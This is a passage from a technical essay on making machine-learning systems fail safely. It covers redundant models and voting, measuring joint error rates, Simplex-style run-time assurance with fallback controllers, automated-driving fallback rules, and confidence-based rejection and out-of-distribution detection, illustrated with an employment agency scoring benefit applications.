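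Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. One system fed images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart, into a single detector. The other ran up to five detectors on the central camera's image. A single detector with one camera identified 80.6% of objects correctly on average. With five cameras, at least one result was correct for 90.3% of objects. By the same measure, two different detectors reached 90.4% with a single camera. Pairs of detectors from the same family reached only about 85%, while the best mixed pair reached 92.9%.

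The cameras were all of the same type and had nearly the same view, so this result may not apply to pairing a camera with radar or a light curtain. A different kind of sensor should help most when the image is the problem, such as when there is glare or a dirty lens. The agency's equivalent would be a second record of earnings, such as tax data. It would protect applicants against a mistake in the wages register, but not against two models that both lower people's scores for short contracts.

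Altering the input artificially is cheaper than adding a sensor, but it is unreliable. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) tested a neural network on shifted, rotated and noisy copies of each image. The network had misread 109 handwritten digits, and it read at least one altered copy correctly for 66 of them. It also misread three of 45 stop signs, and the altered copies corrected none of those mistakes. It read the original and all three copies correctly for only 13 of the stop signs. A simpler network read all 45 correctly, even though it made nearly twice as many mistakes on traffic signs overall. Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to which second model will help with the most dangerous cases, though 45 signs are too few to be sure.

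A channel that isn't learned avoids the problem of shared training data. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes combining a neural network with a rule-based system but does not test this experimentally. At the agency, a programmer could write the income limits directly from the benefits law, so the rule would not reflect case workers' past habits. Its output could still be wrong if the programmer misread the law or the register supplied a wrong figure.

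### Combining the answers

A majority vote among different types of model can be less accurate than the best model alone. In Machida's digit test, the neural network misread 109 of 10,000 digits, while two other types of model misread 293 and 296. Machida calculated that a majority vote would be right 98.07% of the time, compared with 98.91% for the network alone and 99.85% for a vote if the models' errors were independent. The vote would correct the 20 digits that only the network misread, but it would get 104 others wrong because both weaker models misread them. A vote of three models is more accurate than its best member only if the cases where just that member is wrong outnumber the cases where just the other two are wrong.

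A weighted vote gives better models more influence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) weights three models by how often each made dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. The best model received 57% of the weight, so the other two could never outvote it. In a repeat test, the weighted vote scored the same as that model alone, so the redundancy had no effect on the answers.

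*Soft voting* avoids this by adding up the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, so two confident models can outweigh a less confident one. Weighted soft voting classified 98.40% of signs correctly, compared with 98.13% for the best model and 97.88% for a plain majority. Dangerous mistakes fell from 17 to 11 in about 6,300 images. This is encouraging, but no rule can do much when the models share most of their errors. Kohli found that weighting and other established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's accuracy and what independent errors would allow, even when they had access to the correct answers.

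The remaining option is to let the system act only when its channels agree. If Machida's three models all had to give the same answer, the system would accept at most 66 misread digits instead of 109. It would give no answer for at least 373 digits, 330 of which the network had read correctly. The check would cause nearly eight unnecessary stops for each mistake it prevented.

Designers also have to decide what the channels must agree on. Nagao and Machida tested a rule that accepted an object only if every detector found it. A car using this rule would ignore a pedestrian whenever one detector missed them. The metal press should instead run only if both channels agree that the area is clear.

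### A worked example

Suppose the agency requires two models to agree on whether an applicant qualifies for emergency support, ordinary support or none. The main model is wrong in 2% of cases. In 30% of those cases the second model is wrong too, and 80% of the time it gives the same wrong answer. The share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer, so that the check notices nothing, is:

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0048, or 0.48%

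If the second model is also wrong in 2% of cases overall and the errors are independent, both models are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases. The undetected rate is then at most 0.04%, and lower if the two wrong answers sometimes differ. The table shows what happens to 10,000 applications.

| Outcome | Errors as in the example | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 9,660 | 9,604 |
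| Models disagree, so a case worker decides | 292 | at least 392 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 48 | at most 4 |

Without the second model, 200 applicants would get a wrong result. The check catches 152 of these errors if the case workers decide correctly. To find them, staff have to read 292 files, including 140 that the main model got right, which takes about 49 hours at ten minutes per file. Reading 292 files chosen at random would uncover only about six errors, so the second model makes good use of staff time even though its errors are far from independent of the main model's.

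Correlated errors also produce fewer disagreements, so models that rarely disagree aren't necessarily reliable. If the only possible answers were "qualifies" and "doesn't qualify", every shared error would go undetected, and the rate would be 0.6%.

### Measuring joint failure

Gorbett and colleagues point out that the joint error rate can't exceed the error rate of the better model. Without measuring the joint rate, the provider in the example knows only that it is between zero and 2%.

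To measure how often both channels give the same wrong answer, the provider needs to run them on every case in a random sample of realistic cases with reliable answers. Labelling only the cases where the channels disagree would cost less, but it would miss all of these shared errors, which comparing the channels can't detect.

If the true rate is 0.48%, a sample of 1,000 cases will contain about five joint errors. Five errors give a 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 1.2%. With 10,000 cases and 48 joint errors, the interval narrows to 0.35% to 0.64%. To show that the rate is below 0.04%, the provider would need about 7,500 cases with no joint errors, or about 12,000 with one.

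The provider could use Machida's formula to estimate the joint error rate with less testing. The provider first estimates the main channel's error rate from a random sample, then runs the second channel on cases that the main channel got wrong. If the second channel repeats the same wrong answer in 24 of 100 such cases, the true share is probably between 17% and 33%. If the main channel's error rate is 2%, the joint rate is then between roughly 0.33% and 0.67%. This estimate is almost as precise as the one from 10,000 random cases.

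The agency could collect these cases from appeals and corrections, but the sample would be biased because people who wrongly receive money rarely appeal and unnoticed mistakes would be missing. An average can also hide a group for which both models perform badly. If 2% of applicants live on short contracts, 10,000 random cases include only about 200 of them, so the agency may need to sample more from that group and report its joint error rate separately.

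The rate at which two models fail together on test data can rise sharply when conditions change, even if their errors become no more correlated. The six leading language models in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 89% accuracy on one dataset and 68% on another, while the average correlation between their errors stayed a little over 0.4. Gorbett and colleagues' formula, applied to these averages, implies that both models in a typical pair were wrong in about 5.5% of cases on the first dataset and 19% on the second.

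Deliberate attacks can have an even larger effect. When Gao and colleagues altered traffic-sign images to mislead the models, the accuracy of every voting method fell from about 98% to about 62%. For the majority vote, each failure means that at least two of the three models were wrong. An ordinary change of law could cause similar trouble at the agency. If parliament raises the income limit and both models still apply the old one, they will make the same wrong refusals, and the number of disagreements may hardly change. The agency would need a new sample of labelled cases to detect the errors.

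### What a second model costs

In *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2020), Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman argue that extra versions of a learned component require more computation but no extra programming, but Machida says that preparing and maintaining several models is often very expensive. Both can be right, because training another copy of a network mostly takes computing time, while a model with different data needs its own labelling, testing and updates. An agreement check also has to run both models on every case, which roughly doubles the computation if they are of similar size. Whenever the provider changes either model, it should measure the joint error rate again, because the old rate was measured on a different pair.

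Unnecessary stops can cost more than the computing. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller, openly available ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time. By the same formula, replacing one of two leading models with a small one reduces joint errors from about 5.5% to 4.8%, but raises the share of cases in which the two disagree from about 11% to 35%. Few organisations would accept three times as many stops for such a small gain, and staff who face that many may start approving files without reading them.

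Two suppliers may also rely on the same underlying model. Ron and colleagues used coding agents from several companies but still list overlapping model lineages among the possible weaknesses of their experiment. A provider can ask each supplier which model its product is built on and require notice before that changes. The answers don't replace testing the products on known errors. If both products call the same model over the internet, an outage of that model will stop both, while a written rule on the agency's own server would still run.

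## Can a simpler system take over from a learned one?

A written rule on the agency's own server may survive an outage, but a fallback must also work safely once it takes over. For some machines, engineers can prove that a simple controller will prevent an accident whatever the learned one does. The proof requires a safety property they can write down, a backup they can verify, and a monitor with correct inputs. Decisions about credit, jobs or medical priority rarely meet all three conditions. A simple scorecard isn't necessarily safer than the model it replaces, even if it is easier to understand.

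### A capable controller and a simple one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard design, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. It works in three steps:

1. A capable controller that nobody has been able to verify proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the machine safe after that command.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

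Even a poor command is safe to carry out if the simple controller can recover from the result, so the monitor checks for that rather than whether the command is right. Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a command is right in a moving machine.

Simplex requires the simple controller to work every time the monitor switches to it, so it doesn't need channels with different weaknesses, as majority voting does. Working every time is a much stronger requirement, and engineers can meet it only because the simple controller does so little.

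The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, even though Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### When the monitor has to hand over

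A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep every later state admissible. The *recoverable set* contains all recoverable states. If a bus is travelling at 36 km/h towards a wall one metre away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because braking can no longer prevent a collision.

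Suppose a driverless shuttle bus approaches a parked lorry at speed v, and its simple controller can only brake. The bus covers a distance vt during the reaction time t, then v²/(2b) while it slows to a stop at deceleration b. Its state is recoverable if the distance d to the lorry satisfies:

d ≥ vt + v²/(2b)

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the bus needs 13 metres to stop, 3 during the reaction time and 10 while braking.

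Handing over at exactly 13 metres would be too risky, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the learned controller might accelerate in between. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that allows for this. The monitor calculates what would happen if the main controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the simple one took over afterwards. If the interval is T and the strongest possible acceleration is a, the learned controller may continue only if:

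d − (vT + ½aT²) ≥ (v + aT)t + (v + aT)²/(2b)

With checks every 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the simple controller has to take over at about 14.5 metres. If the bus starts in a recoverable state and the monitor applies this test at every interval, the bus stays in a recoverable state.

| Situation | Distance at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|
| 36 km/h, dry road, check every 0.1 s | 14.5 m |
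| 36 km/h, dry road, check every 0.5 s | 20.7 m |
| 36 km/h, wet road (b = 2.5 m/s²), check every 0.1 s | 24.9 m |
| 72 km/h, dry road, check every 0.1 s | 48.9 m |

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these numbers. If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet, it hands over control at 14.5 metres and the bus hits the lorry at more than 23 km/h, even though every component has worked as designed.

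Most machines have far more variables than speed and distance. Designers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or while the machine runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that live calculation needs computing power that small devices may lack, while sets fixed in advance need little computing power to use but are over-cautious. Live calculation also needs assumptions about what others will do. The vehicle in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to its safety controller if its predicted path could meet an obstacle or another vehicle, but it assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time, which is wrong if the other driver brakes suddenly.

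### Handing back, and backups that nobody has verified

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. For the bus, one false alarm would end the trip. The paper's version can return control to the learned controller and retrain it after an unsafe command. A designer who allows control to return should require a wider margin for handing back than for taking over, or the two controllers may swap control several times a second.

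Engineers disagree about whether the backup must be verified in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires strong proof that the backup and the monitor work. The paper's example of a simple backup is the predefined roll and pull-up that Auto GCAS uses to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The other school checks each of the backup's plans during operation and keeps the latest one that passed, so the machine always has a safe plan to return to.

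In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) applied the second approach to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. The fallback for a learned model can therefore be another learned model, if a reliable checker can test its plans before the system relies on them. The checker still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

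### A checker with a veto

A checker can protect a system without being able to do the main component's job. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The small program then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

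This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting one. A hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine relies on the same principle. The patient is what Sha calls an "impossible to verify component", but the pump can enforce a maximum dose without measuring how much pain the patient is in. The light curtain on the metal press can override the camera system in the same way.

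Every veto needs a default for what happens next. The press stops and the pump gives no more morphine, but a moving vehicle still has to be controlled. Designers can let the main component make a second attempt before the fallback takes over. In one such design, the checker sends the learned planner a list of the limits its plan broke, and the fallback brakes only if the second plan also fails.

### The aviation standard

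ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned these ideas into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The first edition (2017) covered drones. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a component's quality before use. A developer can use a component that would fail conventional certification, as long as certified parts limit what it can do. One of the standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

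The certified parts are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, called a "recovery function". In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two rules from the draft of this edition. The certified parts must meet the same assurance level that the complex component would have needed, so the simple parts carry the full burden of proof. For every condition in which the complex component operates, the system must also have a monitor that can detect that component's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or rule out operation in that condition.

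Recital 75 of the AI Act mentions systems that stop outside preset boundaries, but it doesn't require the provider to show that a monitor and a fallback exist for every situation within those boundaries. Following F3269 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but a provider could use its coverage rule to find gaps in a fallback plan.

The German Aerospace Center's cargo drone project shows that a monitor may need very little information. The monitor checks whether the drone has left its permitted area and, if so, ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. It doesn't need to determine why the drone left. The operator may lose the drone and its cargo, and this fallback is acceptable only because the area below is unpopulated.

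The standard also aims to let developers upgrade the complex component without repeating most of the certification. This is an advantage over two models that check each other, because changing either one means measuring their joint errors again. With run-time assurance, the aircraft stays safe even if a retrained model is worse than the old one, although the fallback may take over so often that the aircraft is of little use.

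### A driving trial

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this drawback in a driving simulator. They paired a learned driving system with a safety layer that finds obstacles by applying geometric rules to laser range measurements. If the learned system overlooks a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a stop. The rules guarantee detection only of obstacles above a certain height. That minimum height rises with distance, which limits how fast the car can safely go.

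In the first experiment, an obstacle stood in the car's lane. To simulate a missed detection, Bansal and colleagues replayed the commands that the learned system had given on an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and never crashed with it. Because every run simulated a miss, the experiment did not measure how often the learned system overlooks obstacles.

In the second experiment, the obstacle stood in the next lane and posed no danger. The learned system alone completed all ten runs. With the original safety layer, the car completed only one, because the layer braked for the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues then gave the safety layer the learned system's estimate of the lane markings, so that it could only ease off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. The car completed seven of the ten runs, still without a collision.

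They also tried sending information the other way, in a different simulator. The safety layer passed the obstacle's position to the planner, which could then choose a new route before the emergency brakes came on. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a crash can't rule out a crash rate as high as 26%, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road. The main tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

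### When the monitor relies on the same perception

Suppose the shuttle bus has no laser sensor, and its monitor gets the positions of obstacles from the same camera network as the learned driver. If the network overlooks the parked lorry, all three conditions for a safe handover fail:

- The safety property is still "keep enough distance to stop", but the software has no obstacle to measure the distance to, so it treats the property as satisfied.
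- The monitor applies its test correctly to the wrong picture of the road and leaves the learned driver in charge.
- The backup can brake perfectly well, but nothing triggers it. Even if a different fault does, a backup that pulls over may steer into the lorry, because its proof assumed that it would know where obstacles are.

A wider margin can compensate for small distance errors. If the network overestimates distances by 20%, the monitor hands over at a true distance of about 12 metres instead of 14.5, and the bus hits the lorry at about 11 km/h. Adding 20% to the switching distance would prevent this collision. No margin helps if the network doesn't report the lorry at all.

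Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that the safety layer loses its guarantee if it uses a learned function that also feeds the obstacle detector it guards. For example, one learned program might clean up the sensor data for both. When a fault in that program makes the detector miss an obstacle, it might also mislead the safety layer half the time. If the car always crashes when both miss the obstacle, it would crash in half of these cases. It would crash in none of them if the safety layer did not use the program.

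This rule allows Bansal and colleagues to use lane markings, because their obstacle detector doesn't depend on the lane estimate. But the two can still fail together. Low sun could hide both a lane marking and a stopped car, and the safety layer might then place the car in the wrong lane and fail to brake. They accept this and call the added risk marginal, but their formula doesn't guarantee that it is. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time and misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. If it coincides with a missed obstacle that would certainly cause a crash without the safety layer, the risk is 60%, compared with 20% for a safety layer that ignores the lane estimate. How much this matters depends on how often both errors occur together, which the experiments didn't measure.

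F3269 deals with the problem by barring the certified parts from using unverified data directly. The input manager has to check the data first, for instance against another sensor. This check can reveal a contradiction between camera and radar data, but not an obstacle missing from both.

### Where an automated car has to end up

A car that can no longer drive itself also needs a safe state to reach. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls this the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of the standard's automation scale, the system may rely on a driver to take over, but at level 4 it must reach this condition without one.

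*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the steps for cars that keep their lane automatically at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

1. When the system detects a failure that stops it from meeting the rules, it immediately asks the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime.
2. It makes the warning more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
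3. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may start at once.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances.
5. The car doesn't move off again without manual input.

For a known event such as a motorway exit, the system has to request a driver takeover early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so the request has to come at least 524 metres ahead. Above 60 km/h, the regulation allows only systems that can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

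The fail-safe plan depends on redundancy. The failure of one sensor doesn't by itself count as a severe failure, so the car has to keep driving safely without it until the driver responds or the manoeuvre begins. The regulation doesn't prescribe a spare sensor, but the car needs enough working equipment to cover the ten seconds and the stop that follows.

The regulation also has a switching condition, which determines which collisions a manufacturer has to prevent. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision if the time to impact is longer than v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed. If the vehicle cuts in any closer, the collision may count as unavoidable. Multiplying this time limit by v gives the shuttle's braking formula, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. With a difference of 36 km/h, the limit is about 1.2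 seconds, or 12 metres.

Stopping isn't always safe, since the car may stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better. Newer rules for fully driverless vehicles, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), leave open whether a stop in an unsafe place counts as a failure. During drafting, experts proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach this condition but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft didn't define, so a car that stopped on a level crossing could count as a success.

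### Rules and scorecards for decisions about people

At the employment agency, checking whether an applicant deserves priority takes about as much work as deciding it. So although Sha's program can reject badly sorted lists, no simple checker can reject wrong scores in general. The agency can still protect some narrower properties.

Deadlines are the easiest case. Suppose the agency has to decide every application within 28 days, and a case worker needs five days to complete one. If the software checks the queue once a day, it has to hand any undecided application to a case worker by day 23. This is the same switching condition as the shuttle's, measured in days instead of metres. The applicant with short contracts would get a decision on time no matter how low her score was, because the rule uses only the date of her application.

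The number of staff matters here as the brakes do in a vehicle. If 400 applications reach day 23 on the same morning and the office can finish only 300 in five days, 100 people will get late decisions. The monitor should also count the files approaching the limit and start handing them over earlier when there are many. Even then, the rule prevents only late decisions, and a case worker may still wrongly refuse an application.

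A veto can also work in only one direction. A hospital could stop its triage model from putting anyone with dangerously low blood oxygen into the least urgent group. Doctors can justify such a rule without knowing how the model works, and it can only raise a patient's priority. But the rule doesn't help a patient whose emergency has other signs, and if too many rules move people up, the urgent group gets too large to be useful.

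In credit, neither approving nor refusing a loan is always safe. A lender can block loans whose repayments exceed the applicant's spare income, but this rule doesn't help people the model wrongly refuses. In hiring, a rule can check that a nurse has a licence, but it can't pick the best of 50 licensed nurses, and moving one applicant up the list moves another down.

A scorecard, which adds up points for things like income and past arrears, could take over the whole decision. Engineers can verify that the software adds the points correctly, but not that the points lead to the right decisions. A lawyer can check a rule that states the law, such as an income limit for benefits, against the legal text, but a scorecard makes a prediction. If its designers set the points using the same past decisions that trained the model, it may repeat the model's mistakes in a form that is easier to read.

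A simpler system's average accuracy isn't enough to show whether it will work as a fallback. Suppose a lender's monitor flags 100 unusual applications. The learned model would get 30 of them wrong, far more than usual, but the backup scorecard would get 35 wrong because it was also designed for ordinary applicants. The lender should test the scorecard in advance on the kinds of application the monitor will flag, and send those applications to staff if the scorecard does no better than the model.

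## How can a system tell when to stop or hand over?

The shuttle bus hands over at a distance that engineers can calculate, but software that scores loan or benefit applications has no such distance. Its monitor has to estimate either how likely the model is to be wrong about a case or how much the case differs from the model's training data. Both estimates are useful, but they often miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence on ordinary-looking cases. Most alarms are also false when abnormal cases are rare.

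### When a mistake costs more than declining

Selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The classic rule for when to decline comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W and declining costs D. If the model's answer is right with probability p, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. The model should therefore decline when

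(1 − p) × W > D, or equivalently p < 1 − D/W

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that declining to answer must carry a smaller penalty than a mistake, since otherwise the model should always answer.

Suppose the employment agency lets its software decide simple applications. A wrong decision does €200 of harm, and a case worker's time costs €10 per file. D/W, the cost of handing over a file divided by the cost of a wrong decision, is 0.05, so the software should hand over any application for which the model is less than 95% likely to be right. If case workers get 3% of those files wrong, each handover costs another €6 on average and the threshold drops to 92%.

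The threshold can also depend on the outcome. If a wrong refusal does €400 of harm and a wrong approval €100, the software should refuse an application by itself only when it is more than 97.5% confident, but may approve one when it is more than 90% confident. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost of handing a case over vary, so it could be set higher for applicants who urgently need a decision.

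Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when they are very inaccurate. A network that reports 95% confidence may be right only 85% of the time. Developers can correct this by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them until about 95% of the answers scored at 95% are right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that learning an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold are separate steps. A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which cases to hand over if it gives every case the same probability.

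The consequences are often harder to estimate than the probabilities. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, where the consequences of disengaging are hard to quantify, and proposes setting a limit on the error rate instead.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The table shows both for 1,000 invented applications. The model first decides all of them, then hands a growing share to case workers, starting with the ones it is least certain about. The costs are €200 per mistake and €10 per application handed over, and the case workers are assumed to make no mistakes.

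| Coverage | Wrong decisions by the model | Risk | Files for staff | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 6.0% | 0 | €12,000 |
| 95% | 43 | 4.5% | 50 | €9,100 |
| 85% | 23 | 2.7% | 150 | €6,100 |
| 70% | 11 | 1.6% | 300 | €5,200 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | €6,000 |

The first 50 files that staff read contain 17 mistakes (34%), but the last 200 contain only six (3%). Declining a file pays for itself only when the mistake rate is at least 5%, so 70% coverage is the cheapest option.

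A single score can't show which of two models is better at declining to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most certain about, so a fair comparison has to test both models at the same coverage, or share of questions answered.

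### Thresholds with a guarantee

The 1.6% in the table comes from a sample, and the true risk could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method finds a threshold that keeps the true risk below a chosen limit with high probability:

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not train on and rank them by its confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
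4. Raise the threshold if this rate exceeds the limit, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat.

For step 3, suppose the model made k errors in m accepted cases. The upper bound b is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is δ, a small value such as 5%. If k = 0, b satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ, so 300 accepted cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%.

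At 70% coverage, the agency has 11 errors in 700 decisions. If it fixed the threshold beforehand, for example with Chow's rule, the upper bound on the error rate is 2.6%. If it searches for the best threshold, each one it tries could show a low error rate by luck. The method therefore divides δ among the ten attempts needed to search 1,000 cases, which raises the bound to about 3.2%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was about 93.5% accurate. They required 99.9% confidence. Limiting the risk to 1% left 79% coverage, while a limit of 5% left 96%. On images they had set aside, the actual error rates were 0.92% and 4.9%.

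The method needs enough accepted answers to estimate risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting estimates based on fewer than 50. Even if 50 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 5.8%.

*Conformal prediction* instead produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Suppose the agency's model chooses between emergency support, ordinary support and none, and the provider has 999 past applications with reliable answers. The provider records the probability the model gave to the right outcome in each case, then finds the highest value that at least 950 of the 999 reach, say 12%. For a new application, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 12%. If the probabilities are 90%, 7% and 3%, only one outcome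 qualifies and the software can decide. If they are 60%, 35% and 5%, two qualify and a case worker takes over.

The 95% applies to all the sets together, so the automatic decisions can be wrong more than 5% of the time. If 80% of applications get a single outcome and every larger set contains the right answer, then all the misses fall on the automatic decisions, and about 6% of those are wrong (5 in 80). *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested three systems based on Claude Opus on 200 cases with a target of 90%, and they reached between 90.1% and 91.3%. But a provider that wants to limit wrong decisions needs a method that limits risk among the cases the system answers. One such method is Learn Then Test, which *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies to choices between two actions.

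All these guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the calibration data. If parliament raises the income limit, or a recession brings in people who have never applied before, the guarantee no longer holds, and the calculation will not show it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* is an attempt to notice when that assumption fails for a particular case. A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm above a threshold. There are four common kinds of score:

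- The top softmax probability is the probability of the model's most likely answer. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model can give a high one to an input that fits none of its answers.
- The energy score uses the raw numbers (z) from which the network calculates its probabilities: energy = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …). Raw numbers of 12, 7 and 2 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do 5, 0 and −5, because only the differences count. The energy is about −12 in the first case and −5 in the second, so the second input looks less familiar.
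- Distance scores measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from those of the training examples, either from the average of each class or from the nearest examples.
- Ensemble disagreement compares the answers of several models, so it misses any mistake they share.

To avoid the computation needed to train an ensemble, developers can run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this variation to decide when a network should decline to classify an ImageNet image. When the network answered for 60% of the images, it got more than 20% of those wrong, compared with 10% when they used the top softmax probability instead.

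In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting images outside the classes a classifier was trained on. They trained classifiers on one image collection and then mixed in pictures of other things. For CIFAR-10, the "near" pictures show other everyday objects, while the "far" ones include handwritten digits and textures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows AUROC for several methods.

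| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Distance to class averages | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH, which discards much of a late layer's activity before calculating the score, beats the other four methods on ImageNet but does worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. The gap between near and far cases on ImageNet is partly due to how they formed the groups, because they sorted the pictures by how difficult they were for detectors. But near cases are also harder on CIFAR-10, where they grouped the pictures by content.

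A useful detector should also avoid flagging harmless variation, such as a blurry photograph of a dog that a classifier may well recognise. All the methods performed poorly when the tests included blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes as normal inputs.

Most of the AI Act's listed uses probably involve near cases. For example, an application from someone with an unusual working life has the same fields as any other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a third, "fine-grained" category in which the differences are subtle, such as those between medical conditions that look alike.

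### Abnormal inputs that no detector can learn to recognise

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper that proved limits on any detector. The detector trains only on normal data, but in use it also gets inputs from an abnormal source it has never seen. Detection is *learnable* if some training method approaches the performance of the best possible detector as the amount of normal data grows, whatever the abnormal source.

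According to the first theorem, this is impossible if abnormal data can come from any source, including one that overlaps with normal data. For example, a forged application may look identical to a genuine one. Whether to flag such a form depends on how common forgeries are, and the provider cannot learn that from normal data, however much it collects.

Even when overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection can be learned in more favourable settings, such as when abnormal images clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability.

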